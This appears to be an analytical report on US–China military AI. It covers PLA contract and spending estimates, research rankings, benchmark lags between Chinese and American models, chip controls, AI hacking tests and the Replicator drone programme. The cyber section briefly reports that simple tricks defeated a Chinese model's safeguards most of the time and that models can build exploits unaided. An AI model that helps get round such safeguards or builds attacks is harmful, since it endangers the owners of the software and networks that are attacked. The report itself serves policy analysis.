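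State subsidies are harder to estimate. Many of the PLA's AI suppliers have received capital, staff or equipment from the state, and a subsidised company can sell to the army below cost. Much of the capital comes through state-backed venture capital funds called guidance funds. These have raised $1.1 trillion in commitments over two decades, and nearly a quarter of their capital between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related firms, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*.

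Little of the funds' money belongs in a military total. Acharya and Arnold found that the funds had raised no more than a third of the amount announced by late 2018, and estimated that they invested at most $2 billion to $8 billion in AI businesses in 2018. They compared this investment to private investment in American technology companies, so an analyst who counts it for China should also count venture capital for the United States.

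The data are also old. The contracts date from 2020, before armies could buy chatbots, and the 41 per cent equipment share dates from 2017.

### From an estimate to a headline

The idea of parity appears in CSET's own summary of the study. The summary warns that the researchers "can only estimate a floor", but further down it calls the PLA's investment "roughly equivalent to that of the U.S. military". News reports mostly repeated the comparison and left out the warning. The Record's *China's PLA has made 'extraordinary progress' in procuring AI for combat* opens by saying that the PLA "appears to be spending about the same" as the US military. Another article quoted the sentence with the "if" in it, but under the headline *China Matching Pentagon Spending*.

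The South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research* went further and suggested that the PLA might be spending more. The article gave both American figures, but their sum supports the opposite conclusion. It also reported that just 22 of the 273 known suppliers were free of US trade restrictions, when those 22 were the ones that faced restrictions. CSET was careless too, writing in a short notice about *Wall Street Journal* coverage that its report had "found" that the PLA spends at least $1.6 billion a year.

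Two years earlier, MIT Technology Review had taken Acharya and Arnold's estimates, which had a ceiling of $2.7 billion, as a sign that the United States might instead be outspending China on defence AI. Their paper was partly a response to a much larger estimate by VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, who said in 2018 that total spending on AI systems in China would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. Commentators compared this with the Pentagon's plan to spend $4 billion on AI research, although Jamieson had not said that the $70 billion was government money, let alone military. Acharya and Arnold thought it highly unlikely that Beijing was putting even tens of billions a year into AI research.

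### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

CSET's later studies are mostly about who supplies the PLA and what it wants. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) gathered 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They identified the notices with keywords and a language model, and checked a sample of the model's output by hand. The contracts in the 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, so the visible contracts were still small.

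In all, 3,789 organisations bid for this work and 1,560 won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 that had won two or more, to see whether military-civil fusion was working. Hu Jintao introduced this policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a pillar of defence policy. It is meant to help the PLA draw on civilian companies and universities, and to force the old state arms makers to improve by making them compete with these newcomers.

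Of the 338 organisations, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership, most of them founded after 2010. They won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned companies or the research institutions. But the state-owned companies took about 63 per cent of the money that went to the 338. Their average contract was worth $747,000, compared with $170,000 for the companies that reported no state ownership. Eleven of the top fifteen winners were state companies or research institutions with ties to the defence sector. The largest state-owned winner, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, makes military radars and won 90 contracts.

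Fedasiuk and colleagues stressed the private companies, which made up 166 of their 273 suppliers and mostly had fewer than 50 employees. Both studies found many small firms, but the later one better shows where the money goes. The later study also shows how hard it is to classify a Chinese supplier as private. The most successful newcomer, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for a speech processing and translation system. It belonged to the large AI company iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek sold its shares to a group that included iFlytek's own executives. McFaul and colleagues relied on companies' own statements about their ownership. They did not claim that the fusion policy had caused the pattern.

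The study also found that the PLA published 1,039 AI-related award notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. That is a rise of 20 per cent, though the study gives 16 per cent, apparently because of an arithmetical error. The value of the contracts rose by 12.5 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with the 343 contracts from eight months of 2020, because the two studies used different search methods and different collections of documents.

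### What the PLA asked for

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, in which the Chinese army describes what it wants and invites companies to offer it. The paper concentrates on command, communications, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting, and leaves most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later work. The researchers used a language model to translate the documents and read a large subset themselves.

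The PLA requested decision-support systems at every level, from software that predicts political unrest from news reports to tools that help select targets. It sees such systems partly as a remedy for weaknesses in its officer corps. Many requests were for technology to counter American strengths, including sensors to find US ships and submarines and systems to counter US satellites. Others were for software to make and detect deepfakes. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

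Most of the budgets were small and the deadlines short, often three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting and building prototypes quickly, and they want Washington to speed up its own purchasing in response. Their reading is reasonable, but a deadline is only the date the buyer wants the product, and the supplier may be late. Small software projects also tend to have short deadlines in any country. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems, so these deadlines can't be compared with the time the Pentagon takes to develop an aircraft.

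The researchers also did not count the requests by military task, so the study's list of priorities depends on where they noticed a concentration of requests. The original documents are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually, so its quotations are difficult for others to check.

### Why a contract does not prove a working system

A request shows that a unit wants a capability, and an award shows that a supplier has promised to provide it. Public notices rarely show whether the supplier delivered it or whether soldiers use it. CSET found over 9,000 requests and 2,857 awards from the same two years, but the difference isn't a failure rate, since the PLA may have cancelled some projects and awarded others in secret.

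Fedasiuk and colleagues argued that contract awards are a strong signal of capability, because an army with limited money buys what it considers useful. But their own examples give reason for caution. In 2020 several PLA units hired universities and institutes to work on recognising targets at sea, though these were still in the early stages of developing the technology. Nearly all of the vehicle contracts used the word "intelligent", but the researchers could not tell whether machine learning was involved. The PLA's ground force ordered $900,000 worth of "drone swarm targets", and the notice did not make clear what kind of exercise they were for. A contract is somewhat better evidence of military capability than a budget, but much weaker evidence than a fielded system.

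### No credible current total

There appears to be no credible public estimate of the PLA's AI spending in 2026. The $535.5 million that McFaul and colleagues found is less than 0.1 per cent of Chinese military spending over the two years, and they warn that their sample may not represent the PLA's purchases overall. No outsider knows what share of the PLA's AI contracts is public, so the figure cannot be scaled up to a total.

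Repeating the 2021 calculation with Beijing's announced budget for 2025, about $250 billion, gives $1.9 billion. This assumes that AI's share of the PLA's purchases has not changed since 2020, which is hard to believe given the thousands of requests in the later study. The original $1.6 billion is an uncertain estimate for 2020 and a poor basis for comparison with the Pentagon's request for 2027.

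## Research rankings, AI models and chips as measures of military strength

Because nobody outside China knows how much the PLA spends on AI, many analysts instead compare Chinese and American research, commercial AI models and computing power. China publishes more of the influential research in nearly every field, but the best American models are months ahead of China's, and PLA units still ask for American-designed chips. Research rankings are the weakest of these three guides to what an army can do.

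### Counting influential papers

The best-known research ranking is the Critical Technology Tracker, launched in 2023 by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. For each technology, ASPI gathers the papers published over five years, keeps the most-cited 10 per cent, and counts how many came from each country. In its March 2026 update, ASPI put China first in 69 of 74 technologies for 2021 to 2025. In the previous edition, ASPI (2025) put China first in 66 and the United States first in the other eight. Coughter notes that an earlier edition, which covered 64 technologies, put the United States first in 60 of them for 2003 to 2007.

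ASPI also rates the risk that one country will monopolise a technology. The rating is high if the leader publishes more than three times as much top-cited research as the runner-up and has at least eight of the ten leading institutions. ASPI now rates the risk of a Chinese monopoly as high in 41 technologies, up from 33. The new ones include machine learning, advanced data analytics, advanced robotics and the operation of autonomous systems. The tracker also covers drones and swarms, but the March announcement gives no current result for that category.

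ASPI presents these counts as a measure of research effort and a pointer to future capability, not as a measure of current capability. A lead in research papers does not always mean a lead in technology, as generative AI shows. ASPI gave China the high rating in that field in December 2025, which means that Chinese institutions had published more than three times as many top-cited papers as those of any other country. Yet American companies had the best generative models then and still do. These companies publish little about how they build their models, so a count of papers misses much of the most important work. Weapons laboratories publish even less. ASPI also found that the United States employed the largest share of the researchers behind the most cited 1 per cent of papers, so ranking countries by where those researchers work would have given a different result.

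Iran's research rankings are also a mixed guide to its military strength. It ranked fourth for research on drones and swarms from 2011 to 2015, and has since become a major producer of attack drones. It has also ranked third for a decade in research on air-independent propulsion, which lets a submarine stay under water for weeks, but few people would consider its submarine force the third strongest in the world.

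The lower places are also unstable. Britain was among the top five countries in 48 technologies in December 2025 but in only 40 in April 2026, and British science can't have changed that much in four months. China's leads are too large to be explained by this kind of noise. China does so much good research on robotics that it will probably have plenty of engineers who can build military robots, so there is reason to expect its forces to improve over the next decade. But this research is poor evidence of which army has better AI today.

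### How far behind the best Chinese models are

Tests of AI models are better evidence than papers because they measure a finished product. Most of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, while the leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers of formidable open-weight systems. The gap in performance between open and closed models is therefore a fair approximation of the gap between Chinese and American models.

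Evaluators usually express the gap in time, by asking how long ago an American model first reached the Chinese model's score. The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The research group Epoch AI has an index of its own, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch's separate index of hacking skills. Governments run tests too. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), evaluated a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in April, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on both models in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

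| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Skills tested | Time behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | The best available, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
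| Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Some of the spread comes from the date of the comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on Raschka's index. An American model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because another month had passed, and the top American score had risen to 368. A single new Chinese release could shrink the gap immediately. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi scored above every American model except one on a different Artificial Analysis index in October.

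The choice of tests has a larger effect on the estimated lag. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind the best American models. CAISI put the lag at eight months after adding tests that DeepSeek had not reported, some of them private. V4 Pro scored 90 per cent on a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, close to the 96 per cent scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on two private tests, scoring 44 per cent against 78 on rewriting programs in another language and 46 against 79 on abstract puzzles.

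CAISI combined these results with a method from school testing, called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θ<sub>i</sub>, each task *j* has a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p<sub>ij</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

A model has an even chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI then rescaled the abilities so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task are about 13 times better. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

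CAISI has a national interest in the result, but it committed to its benchmarks in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the answers may leak into its training data. If Kimi K3.1 Pro also does worse on questions it has never seen, the estimate of three months is too short.

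It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. AISI found that the lag in hacking, which was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, had narrowed. But Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in general skills, on its *Open-weight models* page, rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Chinese developers have gained more clearly on price. In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models cost more and performed worse than American ones, but by April DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

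### What the PLA wants with American chips and Chinese models

An army can use advanced chips to train its own models, which takes thousands of chips running for weeks, or to run models that others have trained, which takes far fewer. The same chips also speed up simulations of weapons and sensors.

The best public evidence of PLA demand for AI hardware and models comes from the purchase requests that CSET collects. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) reported hundreds of requests since 2023 for advanced American-designed hardware, and others for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek.

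| Date | What a PLA unit asked for |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips |
| March 2025 | A practice range for cyber operations that works with DeepSeek and offers "intelligent attack" |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, for modelling infrared and electromagnetic characteristics with DeepSeek and Alibaba models |
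| July 2025 | A server with Nvidia H20 chips, for simulations |
| August 2025 | A DeepSeek-based system to translate, extract information, analyse flight paths and compare images |

Other units wanted DeepSeek to help command groups of unmanned vehicles or to support propaganda and "psychological attack". These requests show that the PLA has some interest in American chips, although Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that it "simply can't rely" on them for security reasons. But McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they cannot tell how many such chips the PLA uses, and many of the requests they read specified domestic technology. The quantities in their examples are also modest. Sixteen H100s fill about two standard servers, enough to run a mid-sized model but far too few to train a frontier one.

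McFaul and Bresnick's more important argument is that anything that slows China's leading civilian laboratories should also slow the PLA, which adopts their models. The laboratories trained many of these models on American-designed chips. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how much limited access to such chips holds the laboratories back. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) reportedly trains on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and it produced the open-weight model that Barry ranked highest for hacking. Chinese developers have also reportedly used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. This lets them benefit from American computing power without importing the chips.

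The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 the Trump administration loosened the policy by opening a route for licensing sales of Nvidia's H200. By April 2026 members of Congress had proposed dozens of measures to tighten controls on chips and related technology but had not passed them, and McFaul and Bresnick noted reports that the limits might become a bargaining point at a summit with Xi Jinping. Meanwhile, the Chinese government was discouraging Chinese laboratories from using foreign chips.

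Smuggling makes the PLA's supply even harder to estimate, because smuggled chips do not appear in export licences. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang testified that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said Nvidia had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by the company, and lawmakers indicated that their investigation would continue, Newsweek reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

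### Why a better model may not make a stronger army

Once Z.ai or Moonshot publishes a model's weights, the PLA can run the model on its own machines, and so can any other army. The PLA can also use models built on American open weights. The PLA laboratory behind the May 2025 request planned to use American chips to run "DeepSeek-70B". This is presumably the version that DeepSeek made by training Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, on outputs from DeepSeek's own larger model.

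A lead of a few months is also easily lost while a new model waits for approval. If American models were six months ahead but the Pentagon took a year to put a new one into service, American troops would be using an older generation than the one a rival could download for free. The Pentagon has tried to avoid this by ordering its staff to deploy new models within 30 days of release. The PLA presumably has delays too, and the difference between the two militaries' delays could easily matter more than the difference between their countries' models.

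Drones hardly need frontier models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). A model of that size needs a rack of servers. A self-guiding drone has only a small computer and a battery, but it can manage with much smaller recognition software. Small models are also improving quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A good supply of infrared pictures of enemy vehicles is probably more useful to a drone designer than access to the best chatbot.

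Another limit is that armies keep their most sensitive data on networks cut off from the internet, so someone has to install each model there, approve it and connect it to records that may sit in incompatible systems. An open-weight model is simpler to install because the army doesn't need the developer's permission. This gives China an advantage that the usual comparison doesn't show. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the best closed models on Raschka's measure, about three months further behind than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The United States can still use its closed models on secure networks, but only if the companies that own them cooperate.

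The benchmarks are unlike most military work. CAISI's general tests cover mathematics, science, programming and abstract puzzles. They don't measure how well a model finds a ship in a radar image, or whether an officer can trust its summary of conflicting reports.

### The case that months matter in cyber operations

Hacking is different because the model does much of the work itself. The model runs on ordinary servers and needs no airframe or factory. The targets include the same commercial software that evaluators use in their tests. A model that is only a few months behind can be much less capable.

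The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests the two agencies ran together in July 2026. The hardest task was to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's code into full control of the program. The best American models managed this for 20 of 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none. The models also attacked a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, so even the weaker model could be dangerous to a poorly defended company.

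A five-month lead over China could be valuable long after China catches up. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to selected defenders instead of releasing it publicly. Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. An intelligence agency with the same head start could break into foreign networks and leave hidden access that would still work after the rival had caught up.

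The head start was short. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues found that it, too, could build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) without human help, and that simple tricks defeated its safeguards at least 64 per cent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

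Test scores are an unreliable forecast of cyber war, partly because the simulated network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms. China's state hackers were also breaking into American networks long before these models existed, and they can combine a slightly weaker model with skilled people. Price may matter as much as skill when an attacker wants to run thousands of attempts. AISI estimated that a long attack run cost $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro made less progress. When American defenders repair a flaw in widely used software, they also protect Chinese users who install the update.

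The American lead may be larger in models that the public cannot use. In early December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and saw no immediate threat to the public, according to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). This gave Washington early warning, an advantage that public benchmarks would not measure. Chinese laboratories may hold abilities back too. Maier reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights, and outsiders cannot tell whether the PLA could obtain the unreduced version.

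## Drones: the Replicator programme and China's factories

The claim that the West is behind is strongest for cheap drones. American companies lead in AI models, but Chinese companies make most of the world's small drones and many of the parts in the rest. The defence analyst Scharre (2026) argued in June that the United States will not have the advantage in drones and AI that it once had in stealth aircraft and precision weapons. That is easier to defend than the claim that the United States is already behind. China is clearly ahead in manufacturing, but there is much less public evidence that it is ahead in autonomy, or in drones that its forces could use in a war.

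### What Replicator promised and delivered

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator in August 2023 and said the Pentagon would field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, in the air, at sea and elsewhere. They would help overcome China's advantage in "more ships, more missiles, more forces", according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). The systems had to be "attritable", or cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them. A swarm of cheap drones gives the enemy no single target worth destroying, and an enemy that shoots them down with expensive missiles loses money on each one.

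Replicator cost about $1 billion over two years, according to *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026), a history by Hicks and a speechwriter who worked on the launch. Hicks hoped that a quick success with drones would force wider reforms, and her staff first called the project a "Trojan Horse". Replicator had no separate budget line, so her team relied on programmes that the armed services were already funding and asked Congress to move money between accounts. Three months after the launch, Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that the funding was still uncertain and the details vague.

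By June 2025, two months before the deadline, the Pentagon had delivered "hundreds" of systems and had thousands more on contract, according to a former official cited by Hicks and Sherman. The official left the Defense Innovation Unit, which ran much of the programme, that month. The Congressional Research Service also cites a former official for its figure of only hundreds fielded by the summer deadline. Deliveries were continuing, so the total at the end of August was probably higher, though it is unlikely to have reached several thousand. Pete Hegseth, the current defense secretary, told Congress in 2025 that Replicator had made "enormous strides" towards thousands of systems, which is not a claim that it had delivered them. Hicks and Sherman write that they cannot say whether industry met the goal on time, and that it may have done so since.

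Most of the drones delivered by the deadline were Switchblades, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. A Switchblade is a small flying bomb that can circle while its operator looks for a target. It costs roughly $100,000, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Replicator's whole budget would have bought about 10,000 Switchblades or more than a million of the cheaper drones. But the Switchblade flies further and carries a bigger warhead, so comparing them on price alone is unfair. The cheapest drones could not cross the Taiwan Strait, which is about 80 miles wide at its narrowest. The Congressional Research Service questioned whether even Replicator's systems had the range for a war in the Pacific.

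### Two accidents off California

The sea drones had the most visible problems. In June 2025 a support boat was towing an autonomous boat made by BlackSea when the drone suddenly accelerated. The drone capsized the support boat and threw the captain into the water, according to StratNews Global. The drones' engines were supposed to be in neutral and their autonomy mode off during the tow, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). The test was part of Replicator, whose deadline was less than two months away.

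In July a drone boat stalled during another Navy test. While officials tried to fix the software, another hit its side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water, The Japan Times (2025) reported. The boats came from rival companies, BlackSea and Saronic. A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers.

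The Pentagon replied that it was taking a "competitive and iterative approach" to testing, according to The Independent. That is a fair answer to the collision, since tests are supposed to expose faults, but it is less convincing for the tow, where a person was close to a machine that should have been inactive. The Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was making dozens of boats a month, so a fault found late could already be in many of them.

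### Why it fell short, and where it went

Accounts of Replicator's failure differ mainly in what they blame. The Defense One commentary *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* blames the choice of hardware. Some systems were unfinished or existed only as concepts, and others were too expensive and slow to make. The Pentagon also never obtained software that could command large swarms of different drones. Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that the bureaucracy was at fault. The armed services made the team use their existing contracts, and a committee of the services chose the aircraft. Separate offices then managed the Switchblade's airframe and its munition. Hicks and Sherman place more of the blame on Congress, whose stopgap budgets had frozen spending for a total of nearly five years since 2011.

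These explanations are compatible. Hicks had presented the lack of a separate budget as a way to avoid "new bureaucracy", but it meant Replicator had to rely on the existing bureaucracy.

In late 2025 the Pentagon folded Replicator into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, for which it later requested $54.6 billion. The programme's second phase, for defence against drones, went to a separate task force. Defense One describes this as the end of Replicator, but Hicks and Sherman stress that the work continued and quote the US commander in the Pacific, who said in December 2025 that it was "very much alive". The new group gives more attention to software that can run on many kinds of cheap drone.

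A smaller project did better. In summer 2025 a little-known company, SpektreWorks, won a $30 million contract for LUCAS, an attack drone that it had copied from Iran's Shahed. US forces were flying it in combat less than a year later. Steckler reports that SpektreWorks may have had as few as fifteen employees, and it is unclear how many drones it can make. The Pentagon can evidently buy a simple drone quickly, but it has yet to show that it can quickly buy very large numbers of them.

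### Who can build a million drones

Chinese companies have more than 80 per cent of the world market for commercial drones and 90 per cent of the American one, according to Steckler. The largest, DJI, also dominates the supply of many components. These market shares show that China has the factories, workers and suppliers to make small drones in huge numbers, though they cover civilian machines and do not measure how many drones the PLA owns. Russia and Ukraine have both built weapons from Chinese parts, and China could do the same with fewer obstacles.

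For decades the United States armed forces have had only a few thousand drones. The Army's new SkyFoundry programme aims to make and buy "millions" within two to three years. Two million over three years would average about 56,000 a month, well below the hundreds of thousands a month that Ukraine makes.

American drones are expensive partly because the law keeps Chinese components out of US weapons. One manufacturer said that this made building drones in the United States "literally 100 times more expensive", which may be true of some parts but is hard to believe of whole drones. Higher wages also add to the cost. A Ukrainian drone maker told Steckler that its average worker earned $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American earns.

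The ban is also hard to enforce. Many drones on the Pentagon's approved list still contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers. Allies can fill part of the gap. A Ukrainian company with a British partner won the first round of a Pentagon competition for over $1 billion in contracts, finishing more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. But Ukraine still relies on Chinese parts too. If Beijing cut off exports during a crisis, Western production could slow when armies needed it most. This dependence is better evidence of a Western disadvantage than the market shares are, because China could exploit it without fielding any drones.

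The West's disadvantage is mainly in small electric drones. Large uncrewed jets and ships need engines, radars and advanced chips, and the United States and its allies still dominate the market for the chips that run AI on board. Both Russian and Ukrainian drones have carried Nvidia processors, which Russia gets through grey-market dealers.

### How much AI is in a drone

Drone counts are a poor measure of military AI because drones can be mass-produced without any AI. Most drones in Ukraine depend on a pilot's skill, and many trail a fibre-optic cable so that the enemy cannot jam the link.

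Software can make up for a smaller number of drones, however. Steckler cites a CSIS estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for $300. Suppose that a drone costs $1,000 and gets through 15 per cent of the time:

- Without the module, each drone that arrives costs about $6,700 ($1,000 ÷ 0.15).
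- With the module and a 75 per cent success rate, it costs about $1,700 ($1,300 ÷ 0.75).

An army with the module would need only a fifth as many drones to get the same number to their targets. The real benefit is smaller, because a drone that reaches its target can still miss. The module is also cheap enough that a rival could soon have something similar. But a country with a fifth of China's drone output and much better guidance would not necessarily be weaker than China.

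Swarming is harder. In a true swarm, the drones coordinate with one another and divide up the work, rather than each being flown by its own pilot. The Congressional Research Service expects swarming to need further advances in AI, communications or both. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law called the state of the technology "overstated", and the groups of drones used in Ukraine still had at least one pilot in control.

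### What is known about Chinese swarms

Most public evidence about Chinese military drones comes from people who want to impress an audience. The table lists it roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Example | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Light shows | Chinese companies have flown more than 10,000 drones at once over cities | They can build and position drones precisely, but the drones follow a fixed plan and nobody is jamming them |
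| Parades | The PLA drove large uncrewed aircraft through Beijing on trucks in September 2025 | The PLA has airframes, or at least full-size models, that it wants others to see |
| Company demonstrations | China Electronics Technology Group flew 119 small drones together in 2017, and in 2020 showed a truck launching attack drones from tubes | The hardware worked at least once, in conditions that the company chose |
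| Purchase requests | In 2023 or 2024 a PLA unit asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft over 200 miles | The PLA wants the capability and may pay for it |
| Combat | No known case of a PLA swarm | Nothing yet |

The purchase request is the most useful of these because it was an attempt to buy something. It also suggests that the unit lacked a satisfactory system at the time. A contract is somewhat stronger evidence than a request, but it does not prove delivery.

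America's own record suggests that drone demonstrations are limited evidence of military capability. In 2016 the Pentagon released 103 tiny drones from fighter jets over California and filmed them flying in formation. Nearly a decade later, Replicator still lacked software to command a large mixed swarm. China may have moved faster since its own demonstrations, but footage of them is not enough to show whether it has.

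State media are even less reliable. In 2024 a Chinese state channel aired a half-hour show on the "conspiracy" of Replicator, with many AI-generated graphics and an extract from Hicks's launch speech. Replicator had delivered few drones at the time. Hicks and Sherman write that the PLA was one of the audiences for a later speech on Replicator. A Chinese viewer could have taken the show as proof of a working drone force, and an American analyst could make the same mistake about a Chinese parade.

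### Eight barriers to using drones

A country with enough drones still has to get its forces to use them well. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed soldiers, officials and companies and sorted the obstacles in the US military into eight groups. He mostly asks which of them a major war would remove. The last column below covers the narrower question of what money alone would do.

| Barrier | Drone example | Would more money remove it? |
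|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-recognition models perform about 30 per cent worse on small onboard computers than in the laboratory | Partly, through research |
| Cultural inertia | The Army treated drones as accessories for helicopter pilots | Hardly |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices shared responsibility for buying the Switchblade | Hardly |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk, an ageing surveillance drone | Partly, by paying for old and new systems together |
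| Industrial challenges | American makers lack alternatives to some Chinese parts | Partly, over several years |
| Testing and evaluation | The Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, first flew in 2013 but was not ready for operations until 2019 | Partly, through more ranges and staff |
| Integration | Launch catapults in Ukraine break after about twenty uses, and crews need months of training | Partly, but training still takes time |
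| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan in the late 2010s sometimes waited an hour for permission to fire | No |

Extra money helps the Pentagon most when suppliers already sell what it lacks. It can hire instructors and build test ranges, but it cannot buy a motor that no approved supplier makes. Even when a part is available, the Pentagon sometimes has to compete with other buyers for it. Blue Water Autonomy, a start-up that builds uncrewed ships, needs the same Caterpillar engines that data-centre companies buy for their generators. Until Caterpillar adds production lines, a bigger defence budget will mostly raise the price of those engines or make another customer wait longer.

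Weight is one technical limit on small drones. Better navigation needs more sensors and computing power, which need a bigger battery, and eventually the drone is no longer small or cheap. Data is also scarce. The self-driving car company Waymo has a dataset of more than 500,000 hours of driving on the kinds of road its cars use. No army has anything similar for a battlefield, where the enemy will also try to fool the sensors. US Marines once got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes. Large uncrewed jets have room for more equipment, so Steckler expects them to become capable sooner than cheap quadcopters.

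Money can make problems of military culture worse. From 2014 the Army paired Apache attack helicopters with Shadow surveillance drones. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather that the Apache could handle, and pilots were too busy to manage it. Units began leaving their Shadows behind when they deployed. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for persisting with the scheme. The Army kept the scheme going until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and might have ended it sooner on a tighter budget.

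Steckler also suggests that pressure to spend may have pushed Replicator towards costly or immature systems. But the programme had only $1 billion and two years, so the deadline seems a more likely cause than pressure to spend.

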